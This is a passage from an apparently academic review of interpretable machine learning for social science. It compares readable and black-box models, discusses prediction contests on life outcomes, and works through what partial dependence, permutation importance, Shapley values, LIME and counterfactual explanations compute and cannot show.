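Other explanations are accurate but give almost no information. Heat maps that mark which parts of an image a classifier uses can be nearly identical for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute".

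Rudin's remaining objections concern the people who use the scores. COMPAS doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, and a judge who doesn't know this cannot adjust the score sensibly. Long forms also lead to mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all forms with 130 entries will contain an error.

The argument about perfect copies rules out only an account of a complex model that is both simple and complete. A narrower statement, such as "predicted risk falls with age", can be true without copying the model. Rudin accepts that such statements are useful but would call them trends or summaries of predictions instead of explanations.

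A few counterexamples are enough to refute the idea that a trade-off is inevitable, so her evidence on accuracy supports her main claim, but it does not show how often a trade-off occurs. Her examples come mostly from data with meaningful features, and she concedes that the choice of algorithm matters more for images and sound, where the raw inputs are pixels or audio files. But she also reports image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with typical examples and are about as accurate as the black boxes they came from.

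She also concedes that readable models take more expertise and computation to build. She proposes that, for some high-stakes decisions, nobody should use a black box when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker proposal would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how well readable models perform on the same task. Researchers could adopt the weaker rule with almost no extra work.

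### Readable and wrong

Most quantitative sociologists already use readable models, usually linear regressions. Their problem is often the opposite of the one Rudin describes, because a regression can be easy to read and still mislead, as in Lipton's vaccination example. *Incorporating Machine Learning into Sociological Model-Building* (Verhagen 2024) demonstrates this with an invented survey of 900 older people. The researcher in the example measures worry about climate change on a seven-point scale and wants to know whether people with grandchildren worry more, controlling for age, sex and whether they completed high school.

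Verhagen simulated the data, so he knew that concern rises with age throughout, but much faster between 65 and 75. He fitted three regressions that differ only in how they treat age.

| How the regression treats age | Coefficient for having grandchildren | Average error on held-out data, in scale points |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −0.02 (not statistically significant) | 1.42 |
| Straight line plus a squared term | −0.68 (significant) | 1.39 |
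| Separate slopes for different age ranges, as in the true pattern | +0.57 (significant) | 1.22 |

The average error here is the root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes.

The straight line and the squared curve both overstate the concern of the oldest people, who are also the most likely to have grandchildren. The regression offsets this error by lowering the coefficient for grandchildren. A researcher who compared these two models would find strong evidence for the squared curve in a standard statistical test. She might then report that grandchildren make people less worried, when having grandchildren is associated with more worry.

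The dispute over COMPAS may involve the same mistake. If the score depends nonlinearly on age but an analyst fits a straight line, the analysis can attribute part of age's effect to race, because race and age are correlated in the data.

Statisticians call this error functional misspecification, meaning that the equation has the wrong shape for the relationship. Vowels (2020) points out in *Misspecification and Unreliable Interpretations in Psychology and Social Science* that replications and larger samples may only reinforce the wrong conclusion. For example, a second survey with 9,000 respondents would only give a more precise estimate of Verhagen's misleading coefficient.

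Tests for misspecification have existed for decades, but sociologists rarely report them. In the 2022 volumes of the *American Sociological Review* and the *American Journal of Sociology*, Verhagen found 32 articles that relied on controlling for observed variables, none of which reported either of the two best-known tests.

### Checking a regression against a flexible model

Verhagen's remedy uses machine learning to find out what a regression has missed. The researcher goes through three steps:

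1. Fit the planned regression and a flexible model to the same variables. Verhagen recommends trying many flexible models and letting cross-validation choose the best, so that nobody can make a regression look good by comparing it with a weak rival.
2. Compare their predictions on held-out data. A large gap means that the variables contain a pattern that the regression cannot represent.
3. Find out what the flexible model has learned, and change the regression accordingly. Verhagen does this with Shapley values, plotting each person's attribution for a feature against that person's value on it.

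In the grandchildren example, the best flexible model was a boosted tree model, which adds together many small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Its average error was 1.24, almost as low as the true model's and well below that of the other two. The plot for age showed the steeper rise between 65 and 75, and a researcher who saw it could have fitted the correct regression without knowing the pattern in advance.

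Both models must use the same variables because extra ones can improve predictions but distort the comparison. For instance, a variable that is affected by having grandchildren might absorb part of the association the researcher wants to measure.

Verhagen then tried the method on nearly 630,000 house sales in London. A standard linear model related the logarithm of the price to the size and type of the house, the date of sale, and the neighbourhood's crime, deprivation and travel time to a local centre. When the models used only the house's basic characteristics, the flexible model explained about 5 percentage points more of the variance in held-out prices than the linear one. When he added neighbourhood measures such as travel time, the gap grew to more than 30 points.

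Curves for the individual features closed only part of this gap. Verhagen concluded that the flexible model had combined the neighbourhood measures to identify individual neighbourhoods. He therefore returned to a simple model with the size of the house and the date of sale, and gave each neighbourhood its own baseline price. This readable model explained 84% of the variance, much closer to the flexible model's figure. A researcher who had looked only at the attributions might have concluded that buyers care enormously about travel time, when the model was using it partly to identify the neighbourhood.

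His other case was party identification among about 26,000 Americans interviewed for the General Social Survey between 1974 and 2018. A linear model using age, sex, race, education, income and survey year explained about 6% of the variance in how strongly people identified as Democrats or Republicans, while the flexible model explained about 12%. In the linear model, people became steadily less Republican with age, but in the flexible model they turned clearly towards the Republicans at older ages. Higher income was more strongly associated with Republican identification among white respondents than among others. Adding interactions with race improved the regression, but none of the models explained most of the variation in party identification.

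The method has no rule for how large a gap in error is too large. In the grandchildren example, there was a change of sign despite only a modest gap. A large gap may be harmless if it comes from a control variable unrelated to the variable of interest. The method also cannot detect a missing variable, because both models lack it. In small samples, the flexible model may miss real patterns.

Verhagen and Rudin disagree less than their starting points suggest. Both want to end with a readable model, and Rudin also uses black boxes to find out how much accuracy is possible. Her claim that simple models perform as well as complex ones applies to carefully built simple models, and Verhagen's examples show that the default regression in sociology is often not built that carefully.

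### Contests to predict people's lives

On some social data, the best black box predicts almost no better than a readable model. The clearest evidence comes from the Fragile Families Challenge, the contest among 160 teams mentioned earlier. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) gave the teams data on 4,242 American families with a child born around 2000, as they report in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. The data covered the years from birth to age nine and contained 12,942 variables per family, drawn from psychological tests, home visits, and interviews with parents, teachers and children.

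The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15:

- the child's school grades
- the child's perseverance, or "grit"
- whether the family had been evicted
- the family's material hardship
- whether the main caregiver had lost a job
- whether the caregiver had taken part in job training

They saw these outcomes for half of the families. The organisers kept back the rest and scored each set of predictions as

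R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the average in the training data and the sums run over held-out families. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average for everyone.

The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Salganik and colleagues compared them with a regression that used only four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The winning models were only slightly better than this benchmark, and many of the other entries were worse. The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the true outcomes, and combining the predictions helped little.

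Among the six outcomes, eviction happened to about 6% of families in the training data and job loss to 21%. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* (2025) argues that such differences make R² hard to compare across outcomes. The small advantage over the benchmark within each outcome does not depend on comparing R² across outcomes.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions were so poor. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* divides prediction error into two parts, which regroup the terms of Shmueli's formula. Irreducible error is the variation in outcomes among people with identical recorded features. Learning error, which combines bias and variance, is the difference between the model's prediction and the true average outcome for those people. A better algorithm can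 reduce learning error, but researchers can reduce irreducible error only by changing the task, for example by measuring something new.

The interviews revealed many sources of irreducible error. One girl's father died after the last measurement at age nine, her mother became depressed, and the girl's grades collapsed. The best model predicted a grade average of 3.15 for a boy who reported 1.75. He had spent that term attending an online school from the basement, where he often played video games, and his grades recovered once his mother banned him from the basement. Another girl had answered in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother. This was the lowest available answer, but it hardly conveyed that their fights were so serious that her mother sometimes called the police.

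More data would not necessarily solve the problem. Adding families reduces only learning error, while adding features can reduce irreducible error but also gives the model more to learn. Lundberg and colleagues calculate that a linear model with 1,000 features and all their pairwise interactions has 500,500 coefficients to estimate, while the contest provided about 2,100 training cases for grades.

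A Dutch contest has since tested whether far larger data sets help. In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) asked 147 researchers to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. The researchers first used a survey of 1,382 people. A selected group then used a national supercomputer to work with government records on about 6 million people.

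The contest used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of predicted parents who did have a child) with recall (the share of actual parents whom the model identified):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best survey model and the best register model were both boosted trees, with F1 scores of 0.76 and 0.59. Births were more common in the survey sample, which makes a high F1 easier to reach, but the survey model still had the smaller squared error on the same group of people. A language model and another neural network, each trained on people's life histories, scored 0.57 on the registers.

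Most of the submitted models failed to beat a regression based only on whether people said they intended to have a child, and when, which scored 0.64 on the survey. The black boxes looked strong next to a logistic regression, the standard regression for yes-or-no outcomes, which scored only 0.25 on the survey and 0.19 on the registers. But that regression used just a handful of demographic variables, so the comparison mixes the benefit of a complex model with the benefit of more information.

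Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the error no model could remove. They simulated a population in which births depended only on age, partnership, intentions and chance. Chance determined how quickly couples conceived, whether a pregnancy ended in a live birth and whether contraception failed. A model given age, partnership and intentions scored at most 0.86 to 0.94 on the simulated survey, depending on how many births came from failed contraception. The best real model scored well below this, so chance in reproduction cannot account for all of its error. Better data or methods might remove some of the remaining error, or other kinds of chance might make it unavoidable.

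Sample size is probably not the main obstacle. The register model improved very little beyond about 100,000 training cases. Sivak and Stulp (2026), in *Are births predictable with linked survey and register data?*, found that adding the register model's predictions as a feature improved the survey model only slightly.

### When a black box is worth its cost

Salganik and colleagues advise policymakers to ask whether any available model is accurate enough for its purpose, whether a complex model beats a simple one or a human expert, and whether the improvement justifies the resources needed to build, test and understand it. Social scientists can ask the same questions, but they should give the simple model access to the same features as the complex one, as Verhagen recommends. Otherwise, the complex model may predict better only because it has more features.

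If the two models perform about equally well on held-out data, the black box adds nothing to a forecast, and the researcher should use the readable one. If the black box is clearly better, she can first try to improve the readable model by adding curves, interactions or separate baselines for groups. A black box that still performs better may be worth using to forecast or to measure. When the aim is to describe an association, the remaining gap suggests that the readable model still misses part of the pattern.

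Researchers can also get evidence from a black box without interpreting it. *In Machine Learning, Can Good Predictive Models also be Interpretable?* (Desmarais 2024) describes a study by Bruce Desmarais and Skyler Cranmer of when military disputes between countries begin. They trained twelve machine learning models on data from the previous one, five or ten years. The five- and ten-year versions predicted new disputes significantly better than the one-year version, which counts against the common practice of modelling conflict with data from the previous year alone. This conclusion rests on the models' accuracy on held-out data, so Desmarais and Cranmer did not have to explain how any of the models worked.

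The case for a black box is strongest when the data do not come as meaningful features. *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025) used essays by people born in Britain in 1958 to predict their cognitive ability and education, and did about as well as or better than genetic data or expert assessment. A short equation cannot take an essay as input unless somebody first decides what to count in it. But according to the study, accurate prediction does not reveal what connects the essays to the outcomes.

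Turning ordinary records into text does not automatically bring the same benefit. In *Language Models for Predicting Life Outcomes*, Satish, Hafner and colleagues converted the Dutch registers into written life stories and trained a language model on them to predict births. The model beat a simple demographic benchmark, and it improved when the stories also included predictions from a tree-based model trained on the original tables.

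## What the common explanation methods compute

A researcher who chooses a black-box model for its accuracy still has to find out how it behaves. Most post-hoc methods involve changing the trained model's inputs and recording how its outputs change, so they work on almost any kind of model. In the University of Chicago workshop *Interpreting and explaining machine learning models*, Soltoff (2022) presented several such methods as relevant to many social scientific questions. The methods measure different things, so two of them can rank the same features in opposite orders without either being wrong.

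A small invented model makes the differences easy to check by hand. It predicts a worker's yearly earnings in thousands of dollars:

predicted earnings = 10 + 2 × schooling + 0.5 × experience

Schooling has a mean of 12 years and a standard deviation of 3, and experience has a mean of 20 years and a standard deviation of 14. The average prediction is therefore 10 + 24 + 10 = 44. A worker with 10 years of schooling and 30 of experience has predicted earnings of 10 + 20 + 15 = 45. This equation can be understood without a post-hoc method, and its known coefficients provide a check on each method's output.

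### Curves for a single feature

A partial dependence curve shows how the average prediction changes with one feature. To draw it for schooling, the researcher sets everyone's schooling to 8 years, leaves their other features alone and averages the model's predictions. She then does the same for 9 years, 10 years and so on. For feature j and N people, the curve is

PDⱼ(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ f(x, xᵢ,₋ⱼ)

where f is the model and xᵢ,₋ⱼ stands for person i's values on all the other features. In the earnings model, the curve for schooling is 20 + 2 × schooling, a straight line with the right slope.

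An individual conditional expectation curve shows how one person's prediction changes with a feature, without averaging across people. For the worker with 30 years of experience, the curve is 25 + 2 × schooling. All the workers' curves are parallel here because the model has no interactions. If a model's predictions rose with schooling for half the workers and fell equally for the other half, the partial dependence curve would be flat, and only the individual curves would show that schooling affected the predictions.

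Both kinds of curve can require predictions for people unlike anyone in the data (extrapolation). If the researcher sets everyone's schooling to 20 years, some workers will also have 50 years of experience, which would make them about 76 years old. The earnings equation has the same slope everywhere, so extrapolating doesn't distort its curve. But a flexible model has no data on such people, so its predictions for them may be almost arbitrary.

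Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, demonstrated the problem with simulated data in which two features nearly always had similar values. The partial dependence curves of a decision tree were badly wrong at low values, because they included predictions for combinations that never occurred. Apley then fitted neural networks to 50 data sets of this kind. The networks predicted about as well as any model could, but many of their partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful. Good held-out accuracy does not rule out this error, because the held-out cases do not include those combinations either.

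One apparent remedy mixes the contributions of schooling and experience, as a regression does when it omits a relevant variable. It averages the predictions only over people who really have about 10 years of schooling, then over those who have about 11, and so on, but these groups also differ in experience. Suppose that schooling and experience have a correlation of −0.6 and that the average of each falls linearly as the other rises. Each extra year of schooling then goes with 2.8 fewer years of experience on average, so the curve rises by only 2 − 0.5 × 2.8 = 0.6 per year of schooling.

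Apley's alternative, accumulated local effects, avoids both problems. The researcher takes four steps:

1. Divide the range of schooling into narrow intervals.
2. For each person in an interval, compute two predictions, one with schooling at the top of the interval and one with schooling at the bottom, and subtract the second from the first.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval upwards, and shift the curve so that its mean over the data is zero.

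In symbols,

ALEⱼ(x) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [f(zₖ, xᵢ,₋ⱼ) − f(zₖ₋₁, xᵢ,₋ⱼ)] − constant

The outer sum runs over the intervals up to the one that contains x, and the inner sum runs over the nₖ people in interval k, whose edges are zₖ₋₁ and zₖ. Each person's schooling is changed only to the edges of their own interval, so there is little extrapolation. Their experience is the same in both predictions, so it cancels out. For the earnings model, the result is 2 × (schooling − 12), which has the correct slope regardless of the correlation between schooling and experience.

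The method also takes less computation, since it needs only two predictions per person however many intervals there are. It works less well when features interact strongly. If a model multiplies two correlated features, the accumulated curve for each can be U-shaped while the partial dependence curve is flat. Apley doubts that either curve means much by itself in this case and advises looking at the two features together.

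### Shuffling a feature

Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature. Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The researcher calculates the model's average error, shuffles one feature among the people in the data so that each gets someone else's value, and calculates the error again without retraining the model:

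importanceⱼ = average of L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ with feature j shuffled)) − average of L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

L is any measure of error, such as squared error.

For a linear model, shuffling changes a worker's prediction by the coefficient times the difference between the worker's own value and the one received. The squared difference between two values drawn independently from the same population is, on average, twice the variance. If the model's original errors are uncorrelated with the features, nothing else contributes, and

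increase in expected squared error = 2 × coefficient² × variance

This gives 2 × 2² × 3² = 72 for schooling and 2 × 0.5² × 14² = 98 for experience. By this measure experience is more important, although a year of schooling adds four times as much to predicted earnings as a year of experience.

The two rankings disagree because importance also depends on how much people differ. Workers vary far more in experience than in schooling, so giving them the wrong experience increases prediction error more. If the standard deviation of experience were only 4 years, its importance would fall from 98 to 8 with the same equation. An importance score therefore describes a model in a particular population, and a researcher who reports that experience "matters more than schooling" has to say in which sense.

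When features are correlated, shuffling again creates impossible people. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) give the example of a model that includes gender and pregnancy, where shuffling pregnancy means evaluating the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. Hooker and Mentch prove that for a linear regression, shuffling gives the result above regardless of correlation. The scores in the earnings example therefore stay at 72 and 98, but scores are less predictable for flexible models.

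In one of Hooker and Mentch's simulations, the outcome depended on nine of ten features. Five features had identical coefficients, and two of those five had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. In random forests and neural networks, the correlated pair ranked above the other three, and often above a feature with a larger coefficient. In linear regressions fitted to the same data, the features ranked in the correct order. Hooker and Mentch attributed much of the error to extrapolation. Shuffling one feature of a correlated pair produced many combinations far from any training case, where the models' predictions could vary widely even when the feature had no influence on the outcome.

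A researcher can avoid this by replacing each worker's schooling only with values that are plausible given the worker's experience. With a correlation of −0.6, experience accounts for 36% of the variance in schooling, so the shuffling affects only the remaining 64%. The conditional importance of schooling is then 0.64 × 72 = 46, and that of experience is 0.64 × 98 = 63. A researcher can also drop the feature, train a new model and measure the increase in error. In the linear case, this gives half the conditional score, or 23 for schooling and 31 for experience, because dropping a feature removes information without adding the noise that shuffling does.

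These alternatives instead measure how much a feature adds once the model has the others. If the data contained two identical columns for schooling, dropping either one would not worsen the predictions, and a careless reader might conclude that schooling was irrelevant. The alternatives also take more work, since the researcher must either retrain the model or estimate how the features depend on each other. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) reports that ordinary and conditional measures often give drastically different results when features are highly correlated, and that both have serious shortcomings.

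*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, including Rudin, 2026) rejects unrestricted shuffling and proposes three replacements that reduce or eliminate extrapolation, one of them based on accumulated local effects.

A correctly calculated importance score may still carry little information about the outcome. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that subtracts one feature from an exact copy of itself, so it always predicts zero. Both copies are unrelated to the outcome. Shuffling one breaks its link with the other, which turns the predictions into noise and raises the expected squared error from 1 to 3, so the shuffled feature looks important.

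A feature can also have zero importance even though the outcome depends on it. Suppose schooling made earnings more spread out without changing their average. The model with the lowest squared error would ignore schooling, so schooling's importance would be zero. Ewald and colleagues also point out that no single score can show both whether a feature is associated with the outcome by itself and whether it adds anything to the other features. A researcher has to decide which of these associations to study before choosing a measure.

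### Shapley values

Permutation importance covers a whole population. Shapley values divide up a single prediction, using a rule that game theorists devised for sharing a payoff among players who cooperate. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted it to machine learning under the name SHAP. (Scott Lundberg is a computer scientist, and not the Lundberg who wrote about estimands.) The researcher starts from the average prediction, reveals one person's features one at a time and records how the expected prediction changes at each step. She repeats this for every possible order and averages each feature's changes:

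φⱼ = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out j. The quantity v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known, and the fraction in front is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before j.

For the worker in the example, the starting point is 44. Revealing 10 years of schooling lowers the expected prediction to 10 + 20 + 10 = 40, and revealing 30 years of experience then raises it to 45. In the other order, the prediction goes from 44 to 49 and then down to 45. Schooling contributes −4 and experience +5 either way, because the model has no interactions. In a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value is always

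coefficient × (person's value − average value)

The two values add up to 1, the difference between this worker's prediction and the average.

The Shapley value for schooling is −4 only because this worker has less schooling than average. The coefficient on schooling is positive, and another year would add 2 to predicted earnings. If the population average were 8 years, the same worker's value would be +4 under the same model. A Shapley value is always relative to a comparison group, so it has no meaning until the researcher specifies that group.

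Researchers often average each feature's absolute Shapley values over many people to rank features for the whole model. Unlike permutation importance, this ranking uses the model's predictions, not the actual outcomes.

### Two ways to treat an unknown feature

To calculate v(S), the researcher must fill in the features that are still unknown. For marginal Shapley values, she draws them from the whole population, ignoring what she already knows about the person. For conditional Shapley values, she draws them from people who share the known features:

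marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version but approximated it by assuming that the features are independent, which produces the marginal version. The two versions give the same values when the features are independent.

The marginal and conditional Shapley values differ once schooling and experience have a correlation of −0.6. The marginal values are still −4 for schooling and +5 for experience. In the conditional version, learning that the worker has 10 years of schooling also suggests about 25.6 years of experience, so the expected prediction falls only from 44 to 42.8. Learning first that the worker has 30 years of experience suggests about 10.7 years of schooling, and the expected prediction rises from 44 to 46.4. Averaging over the two orders gives about −1.3 for schooling and +2.3 for experience.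 These still add up to 1, but each feature's value now partly reflects what it suggests about the other feature.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue for the marginal version in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. In their example, a model uses one feature and ignores a second that is an identical copy of the first. When both equal 1, the conditional method gives the ignored feature a value of 1/4. This is an error if the goal is to find out what drives the model's output. They treat the model's inputs as causes of its output, which is true inside the computer, but stress that this implies nothing about causes in the outside world.

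The mistake also occurs with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, trained a linear model on ten measurements from diabetes patients. The model used only three, but the conditional method also credited the other seven. The method also gives odd results when the researcher estimates it directly from a table of records. If no one else in the data had this worker's exact schooling or exact experience, revealing either feature would identify the worker. Whichever was revealed first would get all the credit, so each would end up with +0.5 whatever its coefficient.

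Lundberg and Lee justified their method with a theorem that Shapley values are the only attributions with certain desirable properties, such as adding up to the prediction. Sundararajan and Najmi reply that the theorem does not determine which Shapley values to use. It applies after someone has chosen v(S), the value assigned to each set of features S, and different choices give very different attributions.

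Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that marginal and conditional Shapley values each have their uses. They trained a model to predict which borrowers would default, then replaced each applicant's features with average values one at a time, starting with the features that had the largest Shapley values. Predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking, because it did not put features the model barely used near the top. In another test, they simulated patients' responses to a drug so that only 40 of 1,000 genes mattered. The conditional ranking recovered more of these genes, because the model sometimes used a correlated gene in place of the one that mattered.

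The gene test is closer to a social scientist's problem, but it gives only limited support for the conditional version. Spreading credit among correlated features helps to list candidates for further testing, but it cannot show which of them matters. Chen and colleagues also found that they could get a similar benefit from marginal values by training a different linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. The phrase "true to the data" is somewhat overstated, because conditional values still describe the model's predictions. If the model has missed a relationship between a feature and the outcome, conditional values may not reveal it either.

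Giving credit to an unused feature can occasionally be useful. Chen and colleagues trained a model of mortality without body mass index, and the conditional method still gave that feature some weight because it is correlated with others, such as waist circumference. A researcher could use the same property to check whether a lending model that excludes race still carries information about it through other features. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) mentions redlining, where a neighbourhood stands in for race, as the classic case. It also warns that both versions have serious problems, since the marginal one evaluates the model on unrealistic combinations of features and the conditional one requires another model of how the features are related.

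### Imitating the model near one case

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations, approximates a black box with a simple model in the neighbourhood of one case. The researcher generates many slightly altered versions of the worker, obtains the black box's prediction for each, and gives the closest versions the most weight. She then fits a readable model g, usually a short linear equation, by minimising

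Σ_z π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

Here z runs over the altered versions, π(z) weights each one by closeness, and Ω(g) penalizes complexity. In the earnings model, with little or no penalty, LIME recovers the coefficients 2 and 0.5. If the researcher first measures both features in standard deviations, as software often does, the coefficients become 6 and 7, and experience now has the larger one.

With a less regular model, the result depends on the size of the neighbourhood. Suppose the black box adds a bonus of 8 for anyone with at least 12 years of schooling. For a worker with 10 years, a neighbourhood of 9 to 11 years excludes the bonus, and LIME gives schooling a coefficient of 2. A neighbourhood of 6 to 14 years includes the bonus and gives a much steeper slope. Both equations describe the model near this worker, and the method doesn't determine which neighbourhood is right. *Why Should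 You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that the procedure has sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. For instance, LIME samples the altered versions at random, so a second run can give different coefficients.

LIME is designed to help people decide whether to trust a classifier. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) reports that non-experts using LIME could tell which of two classifiers would work better in the real world. This is good evidence that local explanations help people find faults in a model.

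LIME and SHAP are closely related. Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if the altered versions are made by switching features on and off and weighted by a particular formula. That formula gives the most weight to versions with nearly all or nearly none of the features switched on, so the weights have little to do with closeness in the ordinary sense.

### Counterfactual explanations

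A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change in a person's features that would produce a different output. The researcher searches for the altered case x′ that minimises

distance(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≥ target

This worker's prediction would rise by the 5 needed to reach 50 with either 2.5 more years of schooling or 10 more years of experience. Schooling is the smaller change if distance is measured in years, but experience is the smaller change if it is measured in standard deviations (0.71, compared with 0.83 for schooling). The answer therefore depends on which measure of distance the researcher chooses, and neither measure reflects how hard the change would be for the worker.

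The search also treats the features as if each could change separately. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) points out that counterfactual methods ignore the fact that changing one feature may change another in the real world. Had this worker stayed in school two and a half years longer, she would have started work later and would now have 27.5 years of experience instead of 30. Her predicted earnings would be 48.75, short of the target. To reach it, she would have needed three years and four months more schooling, because each extra year of schooling adds 2 to her predicted earnings and the lost year of experience subtracts 0.5.

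*Causal Shapley Values* proposes a remedy that accounts for causal relationships among the features and separates a feature's direct contribution to the prediction from its contribution through other features. But a researcher must supply those relationships, and the result still concerns the prediction. Hooker and Mentch suggest that counterfactual explanations may also suffer from extrapolation, since the search can end at a combination of features that nobody has.

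### What attributions cannot reveal about a model

People often use Shapley values to judge how a model would respond to a change, for example by reading a positive value as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, later published in the journal *PNAS*, proved that this inference can be no better than random guessing. Their main theorem has four conditions:

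- The attribution method is complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for a reference group.
- The method is linear in a particular sense. If the model is a sum of separate curves, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own curve.
- The feature can vary continuously around the case in question, and the reference group includes values outside the small range that the researcher is asking about.
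- The model could come from a class rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with simple bent lines outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Marginal SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks, adds up a model's slopes along a path from a reference case to the case being explained. Conditional Shapley values fail the linearity condition when features are correlated, as with the −1.3 for schooling, so the theorem does not apply to them, though this is not evidence that they do better.

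Now suppose a researcher wants to distinguish two behaviours, such as a prediction that rises with schooling near 10 years and one that falls. She may use any decision rule she likes, as long as it relies only on the attributions. Let sensitivity be the probability that she detects the fall when there is one, and specificity the probability that she correctly reports no fall when the prediction rises, each for the model that is hardest for her rule. The theorem states that

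sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Flipping a coin already achieves a total of 1.

The earnings example shows why. If a flexible curve replaces 2 × schooling, the worker's marginal Shapley value for schooling is the height of the curve at 10 years minus its average height over the population. Any curve that is 4 lower at 10 years than on average gives −4, whether it rises, falls or stays flat between 9 and 11 years. The attribution therefore depends on the curve's values for everyone else, and in a flexible model those values can be almost anything without changing the model's behaviour near this worker.

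Outside these conditions, attributions can be informative. If the researcher knows that the model is linear, she can divide −4 by the worker's distance from the average, −2, to get the coefficient of 2. For very small changes, the slope of the model at the worker's values gives the right answer, while SHAP may still fail. The theorem also doesn't affect the use of Shapley values to divide up the difference between 45 and 44.

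A worst-case theorem might matter little for the models people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained neural networks on five tabular data sets and three image data sets, then tested how well explanation methods showed whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. LIME and methods based on slopes sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but all the methods were close to guessing on the images. None of the data sets came from social science, and the networks for the tabular data were small. A researcher could run the same check on her own model in an afternoon.

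Correlation between features can make standard attributions fail even in very simple models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a different impossibility result, in which a single group of correlated features is enough to cause this failure. It proposes scoring groups of features instead, so schooling and experience would share one score.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then testing it directly on the model. To find out how the prediction changes with schooling near 10 years, the researcher can enter 9, 9.5, 10.5 and 11 years and compare the outputs, which traces a short piece of the worker's individual curve. The number of predictions needed grows quickly when she varies many features together. In one of their examples, detecting whether a model was sensitive to any of ten features took roughly 20,000 predictions. That is practical for most models of survey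 data, and the answer comes with a guarantee that no attribution provides.

### Matching the method to the question

Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the field in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. The same caution applies to the curves, importance scores and counterfactuals in the table. Each claim in the last column could be true, but the method beside it cannot establish it.

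| Method | Question it answers | Claim it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | How does the average prediction change if the analyst gives everyone the same value of a feature? | Every person's prediction changes in this way. |
| Individual curve | How does one person's prediction change if the analyst alters one feature and nothing else? | This person's life would change in the same way. |
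| Accumulated local effects | How does the prediction respond to small changes in a feature, among people who already have about that value? | One person who moved along the whole range would follow this curve. |
| Permutation importance | How much worse does this model predict when people get each other's values of a feature? | The feature has a large effect per unit, or is related to the outcome at all. |
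| Conditional importance, or dropping a feature and retraining | How much does the feature add to prediction when the others are available? | A feature with a low score is unrelated to the outcome. |
| Marginal Shapley values | How do a person's features divide up the gap between this prediction and the average one? | Raising a feature with a positive value would raise the prediction. |
| Conditional Shapley values | How does learning a person's features change the expected prediction, including what they reveal about each other? | The model uses every feature that receives credit. |
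| LIME | Which simple equation best imitates the model near this case? | The same equation holds for other people or for larger changes. |
| Counterfactual explanation | What is the smallest change in the inputs that produces the desired output? | A person who made this change would get the desired outcome. |

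## Why a description of the model is not a finding about society

Some social scientists read attributions as findings about people. In *Interpreting Multimodal Communication at Scale in Short-Form Video*, Zha and Chang (2026) collected 162,965 TikTok videos about social anxiety disorder. They described each video by its captions, speech, images and sound, and used a language model to estimate, for example, how likely a caption was to offer information or emotional support. They then trained a boosted tree model to predict each video's view count, and used SHAP to see which features raised or lowered the predictions.

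Informational support had higher SHAP values than emotional support. Zha and Chang inferred that audiences "prioritize actionable information over affective expression" and use TikTok more as a source of health information than as a support group. Happy and neutral faces also had positive SHAP values, and Zha and Chang took this to mean that creators' expressions have an "unambiguous influence on virality".

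These conclusions about audiences assume that nothing else accounts for the extra views. The features describe the videos but not the people who made them. If clinics and well-known creators make most of the informational videos, the views may come from their large followings. TikTok's recommendation algorithm may also show such videos to more people. The article's main text gives no figure for how accurately the model predicted views, so readers cannot tell how much of the pattern the model captured.

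### The case for learning from models

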